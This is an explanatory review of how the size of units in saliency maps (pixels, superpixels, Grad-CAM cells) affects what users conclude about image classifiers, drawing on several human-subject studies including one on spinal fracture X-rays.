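# How the granularity of saliency maps affects what users conclude from them

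## What granularity means in a saliency explanation

A saliency map displays scores for how much each part of an input contributed to a machine learning model's output. People use these maps to try to learn why a model gave a particular answer, most often about a photograph or text. The scored parts can be tiny, like one pixel, or large, like the whole background of a photograph. Whoever makes the map chooses the size of the parts, sometimes without realizing it.

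Granularity is the size of the units in a saliency map, where a unit is the smallest part of the input that gets its own score. A map with small units is fine-grained, and a map with large units is coarse. Experiments with human subjects are needed to test whether granularity changes what people conclude about the model. Those experiments are hard to interpret without some idea of how the maps are made, because methods that produce larger units usually differ in other ways too.

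### Classifiers, attributions and heatmaps

An image classifier takes in a photograph and outputs a score for each class on a fixed list. The photograph enters as a grid of pixels, each represented by three numbers for red, green and blue. A common input size is 224 by 224, or 50,176 pixels. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, worked with a network trained on 1.2 million labelled images to choose among 1,000 classes. Such a network's rules come from training, which adjusts its internal weights until the scores match the labels, rather than from a programmer. Reading those weights does not tell a person why a particular photograph got its label.

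*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) examines a text classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and gets 94% of unseen posts right.

An attribution is the score that an explanation method gives to one part of the input. A saliency map arranges these scores by their position in the input, and a heatmap is a saliency map that shows the scores as colours.

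In the same work, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 images, chosen so that every wolf stood in front of snow and no husky did. On 60 further images, it predicted "wolf" when there was snow or something light at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal's colour, position or pose. A convenient example is a photograph of a husky on snow, which the classifier labels "wolf". Ribeiro and colleagues built in the flaw on purpose, so anyone can check a map of this photograph against a known cause.

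### How four kinds of method arrive at their units

**Gradient maps.** If the "wolf" score were a weighted sum of the pixel values, the weights would explain it, because a pixel with a large weight matters a lot. A deep network is not a weighted sum overall, but close to one particular image it behaves roughly like one, just as a short stretch of a curve looks straight. The weights of that local approximation are the derivatives of the class score with respect to each pixel value, i.e. how fast the score changes when the value changes slightly. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all of them in one backward pass. A colour pixel has three derivatives, and Simonyan and colleagues drop the signs and keep the largest as the pixel's score.

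This number measures sensitivity to a very small change, which may be a poor guide to what would happen if the snow disappeared. Because the number has no sign, a bright spot on the map can also mark a pixel that lowers the "wolf" score when made lighter.

**Grad-CAM.** A convolutional network passes the image through a series of layers, and each layer produces a stack of feature maps, which are grids that record where some visual pattern occurs. The grids shrink from layer to layer. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the stack from the last convolutional layer and proceed as follows:

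1. Compute the derivative of the class score with respect to every cell of every feature map.
2. Average these derivatives over each feature map, which gives one weight per map.
3. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add the maps together.
4. Set negative values to zero, so that only evidence for the class remains.

The outcome is a small grid. *SWAG*, by Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues, gives its size as 14 by 14 for VGG16 and 7 by 7 for ResNet50, two widely used networks. In a 7 by 7 grid, each of the 49 cells stands for a square of 32 by 32 pixels in a 224 by 224 photograph. Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph and blends neighbouring values. The user sees a smooth coloured blob that covers 50,176 pixels but is based on only 49 numbers. The blob's soft edge comes from the blending, so users can't conclude anything from its exact position.

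Selvaraju and colleagues use a picture of a cat and a dog to show what each kind of map lacks. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the pixel gradient, yields nearly identical maps for "cat" and "dog". Grad-CAM colours only the animal in question, but the blob doesn't show why the network labelled the cat a "tiger cat" in particular. When they multiply the two maps together, the cat's stripes become visible. These differences can't all be attributed to granularity, because the two methods also take their derivatives at different depths of the network.

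LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, treats the classifier as a black box and experiments on it. It first divides the photograph into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. A common algorithm for this, SLIC, describes each pixel by five numbers (three for colour and two for position) and clusters pixels whose numbers are close together. LIME uses Quick-Shift by default instead, according to *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019).

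LIME then makes many copies of the photograph, greys out a random set of superpixels in each, and runs the classifier on all of them. Finally it fits a weighted sum to the results:

predicted score ≈ w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Here each z is 1 if the superpixel is visible and 0 if it is grey. Copies that resemble the original count for more in the fit. The fitted weights w are the attributions. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) lists the default settings as 50 superpixels and 1,000 copies. In the heatmap, every pixel gets the score of its superpixel. Running all the copies through the network that Ribeiro and colleagues used takes around ten minutes per image.

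Switching single pixels on and off is impractical because, as *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) notes, removing one pixel is unlikely to change the prediction meaningfully, and there are far too many pixels to try.

The drawback of superpixels is that the image is segmented first, which limits everything after it. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) explains that in LIME, only the regions defined by the segmentation can get a score. If one superpixel contains both the husky's paw and some snow, both receive the same score. In *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations*, Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024) note that standard algorithms follow the visible edges in a picture. A car's door handle or a person beside the car can therefore become separate patches, even where the classifier has no class for people, and a map built on those patches might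 mislead. Some model behaviour can't be shown with superpixels of any size. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", which no set of visible patches can express because the tone is everywhere in the picture.

For text, LIME works the same way with words in place of superpixels. It deletes random words, records the predictions and fits a weight for each word. For one post, it identified "Posting", "Host" and "Re" as important to the newsgroup classifier's prediction, though none of them has anything to do with religion. "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those belong to "Atheism". Words are easier to interpret than pixels because each word means something by itself. But LIME splits the effect of a phrase like "not good" between two words, and neither score shows the effect of the pair.

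| Method | Unit | Number of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | pixel | 50,176 for a 224 by 224 photograph |
| Grad-CAM | cell of the last convolutional grid | 49 (ResNet50) or 196 (VGG16) |
| LIME, images | superpixel | 50 by default |
| LIME, text | word | at most one per distinct word |

Hartley and colleagues consider a single pixel too low-level to explain a decision comprehensibly, and a Grad-CAM cell so large that the explanation could be inaccurate or misleading. They tested their maps by deleting pixels and measuring how the classifier's scores changed, and they avoided human judges because of confirmation bias. That is a fair reason when the aim is accuracy, but the test doesn't show whether readers find pixel-level explanations hard to understand.

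### Four operations that all go by "coarser"

Calling one explanation coarser than another can mean any of four things, and what an experiment can show depends on which meaning applies.

One way to make a saliency map coarser is to compute scores for larger units. For example, LIME with 50 superpixels is coarser than LIME with 500. LIME runs the classifier on images with whole superpixels removed, so each superpixel's score reflects the effect of removing all of it at once.

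SWAG, the method of Hartley and colleagues, computes a gradient score for every pixel and then averages the scores within each of about 300 superpixels, a step Boubekki and colleagues call "superpixelification". SWAG needs one forward and one backward pass, and the classifier never runs on a picture with a patch missing. Averaging can also make maps more stable. *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that maps from separately trained networks resembled each other much more after such averaging.

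Averaging can also hide a small hot spot. If ten pixels in a patch of a hundred score 1 and the rest score 0, the patch scores only 0.1. A sum would keep the total, and *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) defines a group's score this way, but then a patch can score high merely because it is big.

For plain gradients, computing one score for a whole patch gives the same result as averaging the scores of its pixels. Gong and colleagues show that if a single variable shifts all the pixels in a patch together, and is scaled by the number of pixels, the derivative with respect to that variable is exactly the mean of the pixel derivatives. This works because taking a derivative approximates the network as a weighted sum of its inputs, which do not interact. The result still depends on how signs are handled. Two pixels with derivatives of +0.4 and −0.4 average to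 0 under this definition, but SWAG drops the signs before averaging and gets 0.4.

Showing only the top-scoring units reduces how many the user sees without changing their size. For photographs classified by a 1,000-class network, Ribeiro and colleagues set the limit at ten superpixels and greyed out the rest. In one of their text experiments, people saw six words per post. In LIME, changing the limit can also change the weights of the units that remain, because the method first picks which units to keep and then refits their weights.

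A written summary states the main content of a saliency map in a sentence or two, such as "the 'wolf' score came mostly from the snow behind the animal". The technical literature calls this verbalization. The summary omits positions and sizes but adds the label "snow". A person or a language model has to supply that label because the map contains only scores at locations.

In practice, these operations are combined. LIME, for example, computes on large units and also hides most of them. A study that gives half its subjects a pixel heatmap and the other half six highlighted superpixels changes the method, the unit size and the amount displayed at once. If the superpixel group does better, readers cannot tell which change was responsible.

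### Grouping can change the answer

For some methods, a coarse map is not simply the fine map with the same totals and less detail, as a very small example can show.

The example uses Shapley values, which come from the part of game theory about dividing a payout among players who earned it together. A player's Shapley value is how much the payout rises when that player joins, averaged over all the orders in which the players could join one at a time. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) made the idea popular for explaining models under the name SHAP. In SHAP, the players are the parts of the input and the payout is the model's output.

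Suppose a model outputs 1 if patches A, B and C are all visible, and 0 otherwise. If the patches are revealed in random order, the output stays at 0 until the last one appears, so that patch is credited with the whole increase. Each patch comes last in two of the six possible orders, so its average credit is 1/3. The credits for A and B add up to 2/3.

If we treat A and B as one unit from the start, there are two players, AB and C. They have two possible orders, and each player comes last in one of them, so each gets 1/2.

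The general formula gives the same figures. When a player joins a set S of others, the formula multiplies the resulting rise by |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!, where n is the total number of players. Here only the last player to join causes a rise, so each of three patches gets 2!·0!/3! = 1/3, and each of two units gets 1!·0!/2! = 1/2.

The share of A and B has dropped from 2/3 to 1/2, although the model, the picture and the definition of importance are the same. Both answers are correct Shapley values, but for different divisions of the picture. The effect grows with the number of pieces. If a model needs nine patches of snow and one patch of husky to be visible, the snow gets 9/10 of the credit when each patch counts separately and 1/2 when the snow is a single unit. A user who concludes from the fine map that snow matters nine times as much as the dog is relying on a ratio that comes from how the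 image was divided.

Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) prove in *groupShapley* that the two routes agree if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per group, and the groups are statistically independent of each other. The three-patch model breaks the first condition, since no patch has any effect without the others. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) attributes the difference between the routes to interactions among three or more parts, because interactions between just two parts in different groups cancel out.

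In a variant of the example, the model needs only A and C. Then A gets 1/2, B gets 0 and C gets 1/2. A and B sum to 1/2, the same as they get as a single unit. But the coarse map is identical to the one for the model that needs all three patches, so nobody could tell from it whether B matters.

Coarse units still have advantages. The Shapley formula for one unit has 2ⁿ⁻¹ terms, and Jullum and colleagues calculate that going from 50 features to 5 groups cuts the work by a factor of more than 10¹³. An exact calculation for 50,176 pixels is infeasible, so the size of the units often depends more on the available computing power than on the reader's needs. Coarse units can also help the reader. When many parts carry nearly the same information, as neighbouring pixels of snow do, the method divides their joint contribution among them, and each part looks unimportant. Grouping makes the contribution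 visible again, though Jullum and colleagues admit that it can also hide a single part that matters. They see no gold standard for choosing groups and suggest that explaining the same prediction under several groupings may be informative.

### Coarse classes are a different matter

"Granularity" has a second meaning in this literature. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, an AAAI conference paper, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) sort explanations along two axes. The first is the reference frame, which separates "why husky?" from "why husky and not shih-tzu?". The second is granularity, which is how broad a class the explanation is about. The question "why husky?" is fine-grained, and "why dog?" is coarse. To get a map for "dog", they add up the scores of all the classes in the dog group and explain the sum. They expect this map to highlight general dog features, whereas a map for "husky" would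 highlight the fur pattern or the blue eyes.

This is independent of unit size. A map for "dog" can have one score per pixel, and a map for "husky" can come on a 7 by 7 grid. Both senses raise the concern, stated by Elisha and colleagues, that a user who does not know which question a map was made to answer may misread it. They did not test this on people. Their experiments, with ten explanation methods and four networks, measure faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects what the model computes, regardless of how users interpret it. They black out the highest-scoring pixels and record how the class scores change. From here on, granularity means the size of the units.

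### Four terms for what users make of a map

Users can draw wrong conclusions even from a faithful map, and an unfaithful map can mislead them in additional ways. The example of the husky on snow is enough to distinguish the main cases.

Over-interpretation is drawing a conclusion about the model that the explanation does not support, even when the explanation is correct. For example, a user over-interprets the map if they see snow highlighted in a picture labelled "wolf" and conclude that the classifier has a concept of snow, because a light area at the bottom of the picture also led to that label.

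Anthropomorphising a model means attributing human reasoning, perception or intention to it. A user does this if they suppose that a classifier noticed the snow in an image, remembered that wolves live in cold places and concluded that the animal was a wolf.

A shortcut is a cue the model relies on that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. The snow is a shortcut because it appeared behind every wolf and no husky in the 20 training images, and the classifier's output depends on it.

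A false pattern is a regularity that a user sees in a saliency map but that the model does not use. For example, a pixel map of the husky might have a few bright dots near the eyes, and the user might conclude that the classifier uses eye shape to distinguish "wolf" from "husky" when it does not.

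## Photographs: edge maps, superpixels and coarse heatmaps compared

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, came close to directly comparing fine and coarse maps on ordinary photographs. Each participant saw only one kind of map. One group saw Guided Backpropagation, which uses pixel gradients and draws thin bright edges, another saw LIME, which highlights superpixels, and the rest saw Grad-CAM, which produces smooth coloured blobs.

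The researchers wanted to know which method serves users best, and whether mathematical scores for saliency maps can replace tests on people. They did not set out to study granularity, though the results can look like a test of it because the three methods range from very small units to large ones.

Before collecting data, the researchers preregistered a prediction that Guided Backpropagation would do best, both in what users thought of the maps and in what they could do with them. They believed that human perception favors edges over surfaces. They later found the literature on this more mixed than they had assumed and replaced the prediction with open questions, so they had not predicted Grad-CAM's lead in the results.

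### The task and the rule participants learned

Kares and colleagues recruited graduates in information or communication technology through the crowdworking site Prolific. They had calculated that they needed 174 people for an 80% chance of detecting a small to medium effect. Of the 175 people who finished, 168 remained after exclusions. The abstract and the tables give 166, with no explanation for the difference. About half the participants had no experience with saliency maps.

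The classifier was a pretrained ResNet50. The photographs came from 12 randomly chosen classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Each of the 12 trials covered one class. Participants saw three photographs from the class, each with its saliency map, and estimated how often the classifier gets that class right, from 0 to 100%. They then saw six more photographs of the class and marked the ones they thought the classifier would label correctly. The screens for these six were identical in all groups, so the photographs apparently came without maps and participants had to rely on what they had learned from the first three.

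The instructions also told participants in all three groups that a classifier is probably working well if the important areas lie on distinctive parts of the animal, such as its face, and that it may perform poorly if they lie elsewhere. One of three comprehension questions asked what a highlighted background suggests, and the right answer was that the classifier is not performing well. Anyone who failed the questions twice had to leave.

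This rule can easily be wrong. The wolf classifier of Ribeiro and colleagues relied on snow, and it would have scored well on any photographs where wolves stand in snow and huskies do not. So the tasks partly measured how well people could apply the rule to each kind of map, rather than how well they understood the classifier.

### Equal satisfaction, slightly unequal performance

| | Guided Backpropagation | LIME | Grad-CAM |
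|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | pixel | superpixel | cell of the last grid |
| Display | greyscale edges | highlighted segments | colours from blue to red |
| Original photograph behind the map | none | faint | clear |
| Average error of accuracy estimates, in points | 20.3 | 21.3 | 18.1 |
| Error rate on the six photographs | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Satisfaction, 1 to 5 | 3.91 | 3.87 | 3.98 |
| Trust in the maps, 1 to 5 | 3.34 | 3.41 | 3.35 |
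| Metrics with the best value, out of 7 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Participants liked the three kinds of map about equally, with no significant differences in satisfaction, trust in the maps or trust in the classifier. Based on the confidence intervals, satisfaction with Grad-CAM is unlikely to differ from satisfaction with either of the other methods by much more than a third of a point.

With Grad-CAM, accuracy estimates were off by 18.1 percentage points on average. The error was 2.2 points larger with Guided Backpropagation (p = .03) and 3.2 points larger with LIME (p < .01). On the six photographs, the error rate was 0.37 with Grad-CAM. It was significantly higher with LIME, but not with Guided Backpropagation. Guided Backpropagation and LIME did not differ significantly from each other on either task.

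These effects are small. Each participant judged 72 photographs, so an error rate of 0.37 means about 27 mistakes and 0.40 means about 29. A strict (Bonferroni) correction for three pairwise comparisons would also lower the significance threshold to .017, and the result for Guided Backpropagation would not meet it. Grad-CAM's lead over LIME is better supported than its lead over the edge maps.

It is also unclear whether any of the maps helped, because no group worked without them. Kares and colleagues describe performance on the six photographs as only slightly above chance, but a coin flip may be the wrong baseline. If a classifier gets 75% of photographs right, someone who marks every classification as correct will be right 75% of the time without looking at the maps.

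Guided Backpropagation did best on the mathematical metrics, coming first on four of them. One of these was deletion, which blacks out the highest-scoring pixels first. Lower values are better, and Guided Backpropagation scored 0.07, against 0.13 for both other methods. This test may favour maps with small units. With a pixel map, it can remove the highest-scoring pixels from anywhere in the photograph, but a superpixel map gives every pixel in a patch the same score, so the order of removal within the patch is arbitrary. The two conciseness metrics ranked different methods first, Grad-CAM on sparseness and Guided Backpropagation on entropy.

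The Energy Pointing Game came closest to tracking how well people performed. It measures the share of a map's total score that falls inside a box people drew around the object. In the Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation groups, estimates were more accurate when this share was higher. Kares and colleagues suggest that the metric matches how humans pick out objects. Another possible reason is that the instructions had taught participants to check for this overlap.

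### More features reported with edge maps

Kares and colleagues mention in a footnote that they also recorded, in each trial, how many features participants thought the classifier relied on. Participants shown Guided Backpropagation maps reported more features than those shown LIME maps, and no other pair of groups differed.

The measure comes from Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*. In their experiment, maps from LRP, a method that can score individual pixels, helped participants learn about some image features the network was sensitive to, but helped them very little to predict the network's output for new images.

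Kares and colleagues give no figures for the feature counts. They decline to treat the counts as evidence that people understood the classifier better, because relevant features are hard to tell from irrelevant ones and a person can detect more features without gaining a better understanding.

The result fits the idea that fine maps encourage over-interpretation. Users of edge maps counted more features than LIME users but did not predict the classifier's output significantly better. In an edge map of a dog, the ear, the collar and the grain of the floorboards might all appear as separate bright lines, and a user could count each one as a feature the classifier uses.

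However, ResNet50 may really use many features, in which case the higher counts are closer to the truth. Or the LIME counts may have been too low, because a LIME display highlights some segments and gives the user no reason to mention anything else. To decide between these explanations, experimenters would need a classifier whose features they know in advance. The edge maps and Grad-CAM did not differ in feature counts, even though a Grad-CAM cell is far larger than a pixel, which also counts against a simple link between unit size and feature counts.

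### Why unit size does not explain the ranking

The averages do not show predictions getting steadily better or worse as units get smaller. Grad-CAM's coarse heatmaps led, LIME's superpixels had the worst averages on both tasks, and the edge maps, which have the smallest units, fell in between. The gap between LIME and the edge maps was not significant.

It is also unclear whether LIME or Grad-CAM was coarser here. Grad-CAM has 49 cells on a ResNet50. Kares and colleagues made their LIME maps with the official code, whose default segmentation algorithm produces a number of superpixels that varies by photograph, and they do not report the counts. The clearest gap in performance was between these two methods, but without the counts we can't tell whether the coarser one performed better or worse.

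Many other differences between the maps could explain the result. Grad-CAM's colours showed degrees of importance, whereas a LIME segment was either highlighted or not. The photograph was also clearly visible behind the Grad-CAM maps, so participants did not have to match map and picture in their heads. Kares and colleagues acknowledge that this could partly explain their result, though they placed the original photograph directly above every map to reduce the problem. They also argue that the effect might be small, because participants did not trust or like any of the methods more than the others. That argument is weak, because the same ratings did not reflect the difference in performance either.

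The instructions also differed slightly, describing Guided Backpropagation as a detailed map of "specific features" but Grad-CAM in terms of areas. That wording alone might lead people to count more features for Guided Backpropagation.

Methods also differ in how much they reveal about the classifier, whatever their units. Selvaraju and colleagues took photographs containing two kinds of object, made maps for one of them, and tested whether people could tell which one it was. People succeeded in 44% of cases with Guided Backpropagation and in 61% with Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the same edge map by a Grad-CAM map. The 17-point gain came from information about the class, which Guided Backpropagation mostly lacks. It did not require larger units on the screen, since both displays have pixel-level detail. A pixel map with that information might have done better than the edge maps did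 in the experiment of Kares and colleagues.

Coarse maps can differ from each other even when their units are the same. *HiResCAM* is closely related to Grad-CAM but does not average the derivatives over each feature map. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) argues that Grad-CAM is the less faithful method. Crowd workers in that study compared 250 pairs of maps, each pair made from the same network, photograph and class, and typically judged the Grad-CAM maps to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. Kares and colleagues had taught their participants to take a blob that sits neatly on the object as a good sign. Their experiment cannot rule out that Grad-CAM maps led people to better estimates just by looking reassuring, which could have happened if the classifier was right most of the time.

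### Grad-CAM against LIME in other experiments

When researchers ask people which map they like better, people tend to choose Grad-CAM. *Evaluating the performance of the LIME and Grad-CAM explanation methods* (Cian, van Gemert and Lengyel, 2020) used a network that labels the LEGO bricks in a picture, and 80% of respondents said Grad-CAM inspired more trust than LIME. *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging* (Ihongbe, Fouad and colleagues, 2024) asked medical professionals about maps for pneumonia on chest X-rays and COVID-19 on CT scans. They rated Grad-CAM above LIME on coherency and trust but had doubts about its clinical usability. These opinions don't show whether anyone could predict what the classifier would do.

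Khadivpour, Banerjee and Guzdial (2022) measured both in *Responsibility*. They assigned each of 300 crowd workers two of six explanation methods, with 20 workers per pair. The classifier sorted pictures into birds, cats, dogs, aircraft and cars. Workers saw five pictures with the classifier's answers, then guessed its answers for five more.

Workers called Grad-CAM the more understandable of their two methods 59 times and LIME 50 times, and they preferred Grad-CAM 59 times and LIME 45 times. Kares and colleagues cite this as a preference for Grad-CAM, but Khadivpour and colleagues report no significant results on preference. They do report significant results on understandability, but none between Grad-CAM and LIME.

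Workers' guesses also give no evidence that Grad-CAM is better. Workers were right 54.8% of the time when the pair of explanations they saw included Grad-CAM and 56.2% when it included LIME. Because everyone saw two explanations at once, neither figure measures one method alone. The classifier was wrong on half of each worker's ten pictures, so a worker who ignored the explanations and named the thing in the picture would have scored about 50%, only slightly below both figures.

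Kares and colleagues found no difference in liking, possibly because a ranking and an eight-item satisfaction scale measure different things, as they point out. Another likely reason is that each participant saw only one kind of map and had nothing to compare it with. Side by side, even two methods of the same type can get quite different ratings. In *GLIME* (2023), ten people rated explanations from LIME and from GLIME, a modified version of LIME, on a scale from 1 to 5. For pictures that the model had got wrong, LIME averaged 2.33 and GLIME 3.42. That gap is about ten times as large as any difference in satisfaction between Grad-CAM and the other methods in Kares and colleagues' experiment, though it comes from only ten raters.

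Morrison, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Eye into AI*, took more care to equalise the displays. They had 50 people play a guessing game. A player saw a fragment of a photograph, the tenth that one method rated most important, and tried to name the class that the classifier had predicted. Another fragment of the same size appeared every ten seconds, up to four fragments in total. On the first fragment, 54% guessed correctly with Grad-CAM and 36% with LIME, a significant difference. With random fragments, the figures were 8% and 6%. Over all four fragments, Grad-CAM and LIME did not differ significantly.

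Grad-CAM's early lead over LIME can't come from showing more of the picture, because both methods revealed the same number of pixels. It can't come from larger units either, because LIME was probably the coarser method here. Morrison and colleagues made each LIME superpixel cover about a tenth of the photograph, so each picture had at most about ten, while Grad-CAM typically works with 49 or 196 cells.

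The game also measures something narrower than comprehension. Morrison and colleagues used only photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, so players did well whenever the fragment contained a recognisable piece of the object. A faithful map of the wolf classifier would reveal snow, and players would lose points. In another part of the game, players chose the fragments that they thought would help others guess. With Grad-CAM, 86% of their choices came from the method's top-ranked fragments, compared with 68.5% with LIME. This again suggests that Grad-CAM picks out the parts people would choose themselves, but it doesn't show whether the classifier needs those parts.

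### Newer studies and newer networks

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication of the experiment by Kares and colleagues. User studies from this year address other questions:

- *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) has 65 graduate students rate pixel-gradient maps. The method stays the same and the training of the network varies.
- *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) has 200 participants look at maps made from text prompts and work out which object each map is for, with or without a correction to the method.
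- *ConEx* (2026) covers studies with 58 participants, including one where people match a highlighted concept to other examples of it.

All three could involve maps that differ in how they look, but none sets pixels, superpixels and grid cells against each other.

A replication on newer networks would face an extra difficulty. Many recent image classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the photograph into square patches and learn how the patches relate to each other. Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional networks, so researchers have to adapt it to transformers. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), an audit of published work, lists many papers that apply Grad-CAM to a transformer but cite only the original version. Two teams could therefore both report results for "Grad-CAM" after showing participants different maps.

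*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compares attribution methods across transformers and convolutional networks, using automated metrics rather than human judges. It does point out that the enlarged grid cells can stay visible as square blocks, and that a user might mistake the edge of a block for the edge of something the network detected.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025), which is about automated analysis of attribution maps, recommends reporting results for both coarse and fine partitions where possible. Experimenters could run a cleaner test by doing the same with people. They would compute one set of pixel scores and show it unchanged to one group and averaged over superpixels to another, with the same colours, background photograph and instructions. LIME would be less convenient for this test. Its regions are easy to resize because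 their granularity depends on the superpixel algorithm, as *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* points out. But LIME would have to compute new scores for the new regions, so the two groups would see different scores as well as different region sizes.

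## Spinal X-rays: one method drawn from two network layers

Switching from LIME to Grad-CAM changes almost everything about a map, but *Evidence-based XAI* (Famiglini, Campagner and colleagues, 2024) changed much less. It used Grad-CAM on a single network and took each map from one of two neighbouring layers, which gave a finer or a coarser grid. Sixteen physicians used the maps while looking for fractures in spinal X-rays. They were right slightly more often with the finer maps, but the difference was so small that the choice of X-rays could account for it.

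### A 14 by 14 grid against a 7 by 7 grid

The network, a ResNeXt-50, processes a picture in four successive blocks of layers. Famiglini and colleagues adapted a version trained on ImageNet to X-rays of the middle and lower spine. Their dataset held 630 cropped X-rays from 151 trauma patients at a hospital in Milan. Surgeons labelled the X-rays with the help of CT and MRI scans, and 302 showed a fracture.

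The finer maps came from the third block and the coarser ones from the fourth. Famiglini and colleagues do not state the input size. If it was the usual 224 by 224 pixels, the third block produces a 14 by 14 grid and the fourth a 7 by 7 grid. At other sizes, the finer grid would still have about four times as many cells. Famiglini and colleagues describe the finer maps as showing pixel-level structures, but these maps are only somewhat less coarse than the others. Each cell would cover 16 by 16 pixels, and an ordinary Grad-CAM map on VGG16 has the same number of cells.

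Changing the block also does more than change the size of the cells. After its fourth block, ResNeXt-50 averages each feature map over the whole grid and adds up the averages with fixed weights. With 49 cells, the score for "fracture" is

score = b + Σₖ wₖ · (A₁ₖ + A₂ₖ + … + A₄₉ₖ) / 49

where Aᵢₖ is the value of feature map k in cell i, wₖ is the weight of that feature map, and b is a constant. The derivative of the score with respect to any cell of feature map k is wₖ/49, the same for all 49 cells. Grad-CAM averages these derivatives over the grid, and averaging identical numbers loses nothing. Until Grad-CAM sets the negative values to zero, the cells of the coarse map add up to exactly the score minus b.

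The finer map has no such guarantee. A whole block of further processing lies between the third block's grid and the score, so the derivatives differ from cell to cell. If a feature map has positive derivatives at the front of a vertebra and equally large negative ones at the back, they cancel in the average, and the feature map drops out of the heatmap however much it mattered. The finer map is therefore probably the less faithful account of which cells produced the score. (Neither map is exact about pixels, because each cell takes in information from well beyond the square beneath it.)

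Famiglini and colleagues also retrained only the fourth block and the final classification step. The third block kept its ImageNet weights, so the finer maps combine patterns the network had learned from everyday photographs, and the X-rays influenced only how much each pattern contributed.

A Chance fracture in the study shows that the two maps can differ in content as well as resolution. This type makes up 1 to 2% of fractures in this part of the spine. The crack starts at the front of the vertebra and runs backwards through it. The finer map marked the bend at the front where the crack begins. The coarser map mainly marked the spinous process, a bony projection at the back that this kind of fracture does not involve. Shrinking the finer map to 7 by 7 cells would have blurred the spot at the front without moving it to the back.

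In another example, which showed a more common fracture, the coarser map marked a slightly wider and higher area, around the disc instead of the damaged vertebra. Lower resolution alone could produce an error of that size. A team member picked both examples, so they illustrate the team's explanation but don't test it.

### Sixteen physicians and eighteen images

Two specialists chose 18 X-rays of medium to high difficulty from the test set. The participants were eight spine surgeons and eight radiologists. For each case, they saw the X-ray, the map and the AI's prediction together, and could drag a slider to lay the map over the X-ray. They then gave a diagnosis and rated their confidence, the difficulty of the case and the usefulness of the map on four-point scales.

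Nine of the images came with a finer map and nine with a coarser one, and every physician saw the same pairing. The colour scheme differed between two groups of physicians. One group saw "traditional" maps in a gradient from red to blue. The other saw "semantic" maps, which were red if the AI reported a fracture and blue if it did not, with stronger colour for more important areas.

The table gives the difference in diagnostic accuracy between finer and coarser maps, in percentage points. A positive number means physicians were more accurate with the finer maps. The p-values are corrected for the study's 18 comparisons.

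| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases and physicians | +4.1 | 4.5 to 5.9 | .044 |
| Traditional colours | +5.5 | 4.5 to 11.1 | .037 |
| Semantic colours | +2.7 | −0.1 to 8.6 | .373 |
| AI reported a fracture | +13.4 | 8.3 to 13.6 | .001 |
| AI reported no fracture | −5.9 | −10.2 to −5.7 | .073 |
| Cases rated less complex | +7.0 | 9.1 to 9.2 | .004 |
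| Cases rated more complex | −1.9 | −11.9 to 3.7 | .672 |
| More experienced physicians | +6.9 | 8.0 to 11.9 | .037 |
| Less experienced physicians | +1.3 | −3.7 to 7.5 | .672 |

Famiglini and colleagues set the threshold for experience at five years. They suggest that finer maps match experienced physicians' detailed mental picture of the anatomy, while a novice who is unsure where to look benefits as much from a broad area as from a precise spot. The results on complexity do not obviously fit this explanation. If precise marking helps people notice subtle damage, it should help most on difficult cases, but the gain came on the easier ones.

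The study can't show whether either kind of map was better than none. A diagram of the procedure mentions an initial judgement before the map appeared, but neither the written procedure nor the results include one. In an earlier pilot on the same fracture task, *Color Shadows (Part I)* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2022), seven doctors diagnosed significantly more accurately with maps than without, although they did not rate the maps as significantly useful. *Color Shadows 2* (Natali, Famiglini and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up on the task, also reports a clear benefit, but neither result concerns the size of the cells.

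### A lead of about six answers

Sixteen physicians judging nine images each gives 144 answers per kind of map. A lead of 4.1 points is about six of those answers.

No X-ray appeared with both kinds of map, so a difference of six answers could easily come from the X-rays themselves. One deceptive image in the coarser set would produce the overall result if it misled six physicians who would have got a typical image right. Famiglini and colleagues compared the two sets' difficulty ratings to check for this and found no significant difference (p = .175). They conclude that they can confidently attribute differences in performance to the maps. That conclusion is too strong, because a non-significant test does not show that the sets were equally hard. The physicians also gave their ratings after seeing the maps, so a good map may have made a hard case feel easy.

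The team had already made maps from both layers for all 18 images, so it could have shown each image with the finer map to half the physicians and with the coarser map to the other half. That design would have been better because a deceptive image would have lowered both averages equally.

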